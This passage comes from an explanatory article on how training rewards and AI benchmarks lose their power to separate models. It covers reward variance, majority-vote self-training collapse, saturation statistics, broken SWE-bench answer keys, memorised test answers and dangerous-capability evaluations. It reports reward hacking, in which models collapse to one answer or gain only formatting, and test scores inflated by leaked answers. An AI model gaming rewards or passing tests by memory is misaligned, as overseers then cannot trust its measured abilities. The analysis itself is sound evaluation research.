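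Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance for the starting policy. In the example above, this lower bound is a hundred times longer for the first reward model than for the second. It applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. With low variance the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives, so the policy cannot quickly move to a region where the gradient is steeper.

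The second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to write, whereas the inaccurate one gives a high score to one very good output and misorders the rest.

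In the third theorem, two reward models each give a high score to a different good output and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first output but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendencies, so neither reward model is better in general.

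The second and third theorems assume that every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, and all three assume exact gradients of the raw reward. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores but would also magnify any noise in them.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained five proxies to imitate it. The proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A sixth proxy kept the ground truth's exact ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance.

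| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on outputs from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

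The compressed proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the compressed one heavily influences the result for accuracy.

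High variance doesn't guarantee gains in the true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In training, a reward model that separates a policy's early outputs well may give nearly equal scores to its later ones. Razin and colleagues measured variance only for starting policies, so how often this happens is an open question.

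### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When there is no answer key, developers can reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used self-agreement to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched its most common answer to that problem.

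For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on three separate tests rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked at roughly double the starting model's accuracy.

One reason accuracy can rise is that training concentrates probability on the answers the model already gives most often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derived the size of this effect for a single problem in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* With a KL penalty of weight β, fully optimising the majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). The table shows three rounds of this with β = 1, starting from a model that gives answer A 40% of the time and answer B 30% of the time.

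| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Answer B | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if A is right and falls from 30% to 3% if B is right, but the reward rises by the same amount either way. He and colleagues proved that the policy converges on its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right on only three of the problems.

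Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TTRL* that training can take a model past its initial majority-vote accuracy, which this sharpening could not do on its own. They trained models on the test problems, using majority-vote rewards instead of the correct answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another test, the average accuracy of a smaller model's single answers ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy.

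Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to lucky hits. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer correctly gets 0 whenever it differs from a wrong label. However, reward accuracy overstates how much the model learns from a group. Suppose eight answers are all wrong and only two agree. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but the two matching answers each have an advantage of 1.73, so the model only learns to prefer that wrong answer. With an answer key, all eight would get 0 and the group would have no effect.

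A better explanation, from Wilson and colleagues, is that wrong labels largely cancel out across problems. All problems share the model's parameters, and in a large batch a problem's own contribution was less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. To a first approximation, the batch's majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

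Errors cancel only if they have no common direction. Randomly flipping 30% of correct rewards shrank the expected update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When the same share was flipped by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its original direction. This matches the earlier contrast between a clerk's random slips and a consistent mistake about newsletters. Even where majority voting gave nearly the same direction at each step as correct answers did, training with correct answers produced better final results.

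Some early gains have little to do with reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded three models for confidence, and accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. They checked one model's answers to MATH-500 at three points in training.

| Step | Right answers | Right answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 235 | 261 |

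The last row cannot be right as printed, because the second count is part of the first and cannot exceed it, but the first two rows are consistent. The model had learned to present its answers properly but solved no more problems than before.

### How the reward reaches its maximum

In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked between about 400 and 600 steps, then collapsed as the agreement reward jumped. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. If all 32 answers to every problem are "1", they all match the majority and earn the full reward. Because these rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to move the model out of this state.

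Sharpening explains why the model settles on one answer for each problem, but not why it settles on the same answer for all of them. The number of training problems seems to matter. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The smaller sets repeated each problem far more often, so repetition did not cause the collapse.

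Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which each problem has two possible answers. The policy's preference on a problem depends partly on a parameter of its own and partly on one that all problems share, such as a general bias towards some answer. With N problems, each individual parameter gets one Nth of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects signal from all of them. A small shared bias grows as long as the policy is undecided on most problems. Sharpening eventually stops this growth by making the policy confident about each problem, but that takes longer when there are more problems. Collapse occurs when N exceeds about

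ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger the less confident the policy is at first. With δ = 0.01 and G = 0.5, the threshold is about 230 problems for λ = 0.2 and 920 for λ = 0.1.

In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring the direction caused it to return. The theory ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because the network's internal features changed during training.

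He and colleagues also tested how far such training scales. They compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and tuned each separately. Nearly every setting they tried eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

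### Frozen and updated labels

In the run that collapsed, the majority-vote labels changed with the model. Shafayat and colleagues also tried generating all the labels once, from the starting model, and training against those. This was much more stable and performed about as well. With fixed labels, a model can't get full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If "1" is the label for 2% of the problems, a model that always answers "1" gets 2% of the maximum reward.

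However, frozen labels also preserve the starting model's mistakes, while updated labels can improve with the model. Zuo and colleagues found that majority-vote accuracy rose along with single-answer accuracy, and they attribute part of their gains to updating the labels. Their training sets had at most a few hundred problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used over 17,000. Updating may therefore be worth the risk on small sets but not in long training on large ones, though nobody has compared frozen and updated labels across training sets of different sizes.

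A third option is to take the labels from a different view of the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks the model's answers against its answers to a rephrased version of the question, though this would still miss an error the model makes on both versions. With this method, label accuracy stayed stable for three models, while it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting.

Drawing more answers per vote is a weaker remedy because it reduces chance error but not bias. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35%, a larger vote picks the wrong one more reliably. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and note that the bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

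### When agreement is still useful

Agreement works best on problems where the model's most common answer is usually right. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Some of the gain may come from more answers finishing within the 3,072-token limit, because the average answer on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

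The evidence is mixed for models that already follow instructions well. Confidence rewards improved them little in *No Free Lunch*, which fits the finding that much of the early gain came from formatting. But in *TTRL*, majority voting on the test problems raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over four tests from 26.8% to 35.0%.

Developers can also choose training problems by how much the model's answers agree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of their problems on which the starting model's majority was largest. The model trained on these for three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers.

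A small set of correct answers is enough to show when to stop training. In the run that collapsed, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so holding out about 170 problems with their answers, 1% of the total, would have found a nearly optimal stopping point. He et al. suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict which models will gain most from training with an answer key. Among the seven models they compared, those that collapsed later gained more. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires correct answers.

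## How benchmarks stop separating the best models

Like a training reward, a benchmark can stop distinguishing between systems because everything it scores gets nearly the same mark, even though the systems may still differ a great deal in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares that model with two earlier Claude models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows the highest and lowest of the five scores on some of the tests.

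| Test | Task | Highest | Lowest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | Technical support for a simulated customer | 99.3% | 98.0% | 1.3 |
| MMMLU | Exam questions in 14 languages | 91.8% | 89.5% | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 80.9% | 76.2% | 4.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.2% | 83.4% | 9.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 68.8% | 13.6% | 55.2 |

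The same models are 55 points apart on the puzzles and 1.3 points apart on technical support. They may really be equally good at technical support, in which case they would be hard to rank by any score, as with the scholarship finalists. Otherwise, the test is failing to show real differences. The questions may be too easy, or too few for small differences to stand out from chance. The answer key may be wrong, so better systems get no credit for correct answers. Or developers may have trained their systems on the test itself, or on very similar material.

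### Questions that nearly every model passes

Psychologists worked out how much a single question reveals about the person answering it long before anyone tested a language model. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook that applies their methods to AI benchmarks, traces them back to Thurstone in 1927 and Rasch in 1960. In the usual version, called item response theory, a model of ability c passes a question of difficulty d with probability

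p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − d))).

The slope α measures how sharply the question separates models with ability just below its difficulty d from those just above it. A model whose ability equals d passes half the time.

The expected score on the question rises with ability at a rate of αp(1 − p). The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the rate by the standard deviation gives the question's discriminative power, α√(p(1 − p)). Its square, α²p(1 − p), is the question's *item information*. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

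A question is most informative about a model's ability when p, the model's chance of passing it, is one half. The table shows how many questions it takes to measure ability as precisely as 100 questions that the model passes half the time.

| Share of questions the model passes | Information per question (α = 1) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
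| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

As with training prompts, questions that the model nearly always fails are as uninformative as those it nearly always passes. A benchmark that suited one year's models can therefore lose most of its information by the next year, even if its questions stay the same.

Test designers can delay this by varying the difficulty of the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, points out that mixed difficulties let a test measure a wide range of ability, but less precisely than questions of equal difficulty measure a narrow range. Suppose a test has 100 questions with a slope of 1, all equally difficult. The standard error is 0.20 for a model that passes half of them, and 1.2 for a model whose ability is five units higher, which passes 99.3%. If the designer spreads the difficulties evenly over eight units around the same centre, the standard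 error rises to 0.29 for the first model and falls to 0.55 for the second.

### Sampling error and the saturation index

Even well-matched questions are only a sample of the ones the designers could have written. If a model would pass 80% of all such questions, its score on 500 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. By this estimate, the 4.7-point gap between the best and worst models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, is too small to show that one is better than the other.

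Treating two models as if they had answered separate samples of questions overstates the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. They answer the same questions, so only the ones on which they disagree matter. If one model passes 15 questions that the other fails, and fails 5 that the other passes, on a 500-question benchmark, the gap is 2 points and its standard error is only 0.9. Evaluators need each model's result on each question to calculate this, and many leaderboards give only totals.

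In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used leaderboard totals to estimate how common the problem is across 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may make it useful again. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, as one that had stagnated.

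Their index takes the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and divides the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], and S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n by default, where n is the number of questions, rather than to n itself, the more obvious choice. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and if m were n, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

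The choice of m greatly affects S. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%. With the default, m is 100, the standard error is 4.0 points, R is 0.49 and S is 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. With the full size, m is 10,000, the standard error is 0.4 points, R is 4.9 and S is practically zero. By ordinary statistics, the best model is plainly better than the fifth. For the five models on SWE-bench Verified in the first table, S is 0.86 with the default and 0.04 with the full size.

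In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an S of at least 0.9. Switching to the full test size kept the benchmarks in roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The ranking from least to most saturated is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

The threshold of 0.7 for S has the opposite effect, because it requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Statisticians usually treat two scores as indistinguishable when the gap is under 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an S of 0.02. With the same standard errors, some benchmarks outside the 29 would therefore also fail to separate the top models by the usual test. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum score. Five models that all score about 30% get a high S, so the 29 may include benchmarks where progress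 has stalled far below that level.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features associated with saturation. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a regression on all the features together. The effect of size comes at least partly from the formula for S, which includes n. For the same models, with scores of 92% and 90%, S is 0.98 on a test of 100 questions and 0.78 on a test of 10,000. Age alone shows a weak trend. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant.

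The study also found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private questions, and it advises designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks also saturated about equally, and that comparison is more informative because the groups were larger (28 and 31 benchmarks) and similar in age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. That might be because experts write harder questions, though a study of existing benchmarks can't establish the cause.

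### Answer keys that reject correct work

A wrong answer key puts a limit on the score that a perfect system can reach. Suppose a share e of a benchmark's questions have keys that reject correct answers. A system that passes a share b of the sound questions and a share g of the broken ones scores

(1 − e)b + eg.

A system that is always right and never matches a broken key scores 1 − e. As b approaches 1 for all the leading systems, the differences left in their scores come mostly from g, the rate at which they match broken keys by guessing or remembering the listed answers. If 16% of the keys are broken, a system with b = 99% and g = 10% scores 84.8%, while a less accurate one with b = 95% and g = 50% scores 87.8%.

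Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified when it was the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the code and a description of a bug, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove the faulty ones, with three engineers checking each problem.

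By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

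In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called get_annotation. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

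The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best model's score of 80.9% was close to that limit, but a model can also gain points by passing flawed problems. GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those were all among the 82, its score of 80.0% in Anthropic's comparison would include about 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. It would then have about 49 sound problems left to solve, rather than the 18 suggested by the gap between 80.0% and 83.6%.

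OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems had errors, well below what the audit found in the hardest quarter alone. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its test software in February 2026, so part of the earlier ceiling came from how evaluators ran the test.

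Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good fix either. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review passing fixes as they would review a person's contributions. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. An 80% pass rate can therefore understate a model's ability on some problems and overstate it on others.

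OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

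If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes all the others scores 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least ten points of its score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Others have unstated requirements that models may have inferred or remembered. A gap of a few points between two top models could therefore reflect how they handle broken tasks and have little to do with programming ability.

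### Training on the test

Another problem with SWE-bench Verified was that its bugs and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed them.

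In one problem, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had filled in the missing detail from memory, so broken tests and leaked answers can reinforce each other.

Leaked answers can narrow the gaps between scores and change their order. If a model has memorised a share k of the questions and passes a share b of the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)b. When two models with true pass rates of 70% and 60% have both memorised half the test, they score 85% and 80%, which halves the gap between them. If only a model with a true pass rate of 65% has memorised anything, memorising a fifth of the test raises its score to 72%, ahead of the 70% model. OpenAI's interviews show that memorisation occurred, but they can't show how many points each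 model gained from it.

A developer can also train for a test without seeing its questions. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the model solved 94% of the private ones. Without such training for ARC-AGI-2, it solved 69%. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so we can't tell from these scores how much the training helped. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of optimising for the same fixed format narrow the gaps between models even when no test questions leak. This would fit their finding on age, but they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause.

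### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

Some benchmarks now saturate within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9%.

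The same model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own software does. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes an earlier OpenAI model's score of 7.8% on the official setup to the loss of its reasoning after each action.

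ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns use the same games and the same model. On the standard setup, scores range over 45 points and mostly rise with effort. On the adapted setup, they are within about three points of each other, and the highest effort doesn't get the highest score. Whether a benchmark has saturated therefore depends on how evaluators run it as well as on its questions.

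In November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The newer model could beat GPT-6 Astra's best run by at most 0.1 points on the adapted setup, while it gained 7.6 points on the standard one.

A finer measure can also recover some of the lost information. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes on each level and compares the count with the median for people who finished that level. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort on the adapted setup, took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Two models that both finish every game could still differ in how quickly they work out the rules.

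### Adaptive tests and merged scales

A more general remedy, based on item information, is to ask each model questions that it passes about half the time. An adaptive test does this by starting with a question of medium difficulty, estimating the model's ability from the answer, and choosing the next question to match the estimate. As the earlier table shows, 100 questions that a strong model passes half the time measure its ability as precisely as 2,525 questions that it passes 99% of the time.

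In an adaptive test, the examiner has to know the difficulty of every question in advance, usually from the results of earlier models, and assume that the same questions are hard for the new model. A model that has memorised some of the hard questions violates that assumption and will look much stronger than it is. A broken question also distorts the score more in a short test. An adaptive test can't separate models that answer the hardest questions in the bank correctly, so somebody still has to write harder ones.

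The Epoch AI Capabilities Index applies the same theory to whole benchmarks, merging them into one scale. It treats each benchmark as a single question with its own difficulty and slope, and estimates these together with the abilities of all the models. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks and links them through models tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

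To see how the linking works, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. Under the logistic formula, the hard benchmark is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2, units more difficult. Model Y has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is about 2.2 units above X's. The formula predicts that Y would score 90% on the easy benchmark.

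Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of its benchmarks, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. The first two rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two follow from its formula.

| Model's position on the index | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML |
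|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98.4% | 83% |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% |

A ten-unit difference on the merged scale corresponds to 47 points on ARC-AGI for models near that benchmark's difficulty. At the upper end, it corresponds to only 1.4 points on ARC-AGI but almost nine on WeirdML. Scores from WeirdML and harder benchmarks can therefore still separate two strong models on the merged scale after ARC-AGI scores no longer do. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years.

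The scale still needs some unsaturated benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch could not place a model that scored above 90% on every benchmark until someone had tested it on harder ones.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which a single order of difficulty can't represent. It proposes four separate skills instead. If a new model is much better at programming and slightly worse at everything else, its position on a single scale depends on how many benchmarks involve programming.

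The units aren't measured independently either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. The logistic formula determines how far apart two models are. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, so the models' order is more reliable than the distances between them.

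Errors in the component benchmarks also carry over into the index. The formula lets every score approach 100% as ability grows, so if faulty answer keys hold a benchmark's scores at 84%, the fit will treat the shortfall as a limit on the models' ability. The choice of setup matters even more. With the slope Epoch gives for the first ARC-AGI, the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% would, taken alone, correspond to about 30 units on the index, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

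### When saturation means mastery

Models sometimes all score near 100% on a benchmark because they have all mastered the task. Any working calculator scores 100% on a test of two-digit addition, so it is correct that the test doesn't rank calculators. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself, and a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery of the task. If the questions cover the task, the answer key is correct and the answers have not leaked, identical scores near 100% mean that the models can all do it.

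Testing a model on new questions of the same kind is one way to check whether leaked answers inflated its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, but Anthropic suspected that leaked answers had raised the score. An equally high score on a competition held after the model's training ended would remove that doubt. If the new questions were no harder, a drop would show how much the model had relied on memory.

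Achievements outside the test can also be evidence of mastery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it had helped solve long-standing open problems. Open problems have no known answers that could leak, so helping to solve them is good evidence that the model's mathematical ability is real.

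The case is also strong for ARC-AGI-3. People had solved every game, so none was impossible, and the reported scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player, which a model that merely tried everything would not do. The scores show only that it has mastered games of this type when run with its own developer's software. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded in scope, with fixed rules and definite goals, and warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence.

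The leading models bunched together at about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but they had not mastered programming. Their scores had stopped rising because many of the remaining problems were broken. Maintainers also reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and found that some were not good enough to use.

### Tests meant to rule out a danger

Developers also use benchmarks to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. They choose tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, so a model that fails them almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, provided that the testers elicited its best performance. Passing the tasks doesn't show whether a model has that ability.

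Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Benchmark tasks could rule out this ability only in models that scored below certain thresholds, and the Claude Opus 4.6 system card states that the model had roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, that the model did not have this ability. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with the tools available then or soon afterwards, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools might make it possible.

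A simple calculation shows what Anthropic had lost. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the dangerous ability before any test, and 99% of models with the ability would pass. When the test is new, only 5% of models without the ability pass. A failure then cuts the chance from 10% to about 0.1%, and a pass raises it to 69%. A few years later, models have become so good at short tasks that 80% of those without the ability also pass. A pass now raises the chance from 10% to only 12%, so the evaluators learn little from it.

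A test can lose its ability to rank models without losing its ability to rule out a skill, and the reverse can also happen. If every model scores zero on a test of weapon-making skills, the test can't rank them, but it still rules the skills out. Another test may still rank models when it can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as a notable capability. A stronger model could still score higher on both, but neither score rules out a notable capability in the model tested.

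In another test in the same system card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns. Its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. A high score on such a test doesn't establish that the model could manipulate real people, but it means the test can no longer be used to rule that out.

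In February, Anthropic declared all its tests of hacking ability saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every task in one of them, Cybench, when allowed 30 attempts at each. It had solved only 66% of another, CyberGym, at the first attempt, so that test still had plenty of room to rank better models. But Anthropic's staff had also seen the model do things in internal testing that none of these tests measured.

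When a test can no longer rule out a danger, a developer can act as if the danger were present. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the corresponding safeguards, including automatic filters and restricted access. If the model lacks the ability, the filters block legitimate users' requests unnecessarily. Anthropic still judges that the model falls short of the more serious threshold, which is for help with developing novel weapons. It relies heavily on experts who worked with the model and found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor.

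## Limiting optimisation and renewing the reward signal

When a training signal no longer separates good outputs from better ones, a developer can rely on it less or change it. Stopping training early or penalising large changes to the policy limits how far training can exploit the signal's errors. Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of outputs that may be overrated. Retraining the reward model or adding a critic to help a weak judge can restore some of the lost discriminative power. All of these remedies need some ground truth, at least to estimate how wrong the signal might be.

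### Stopping before the true reward can fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to work out when to stop optimising a proxy. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so any reward rises fastest in one fixed direction. As in Braganza's model, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how wrong the proxy is.

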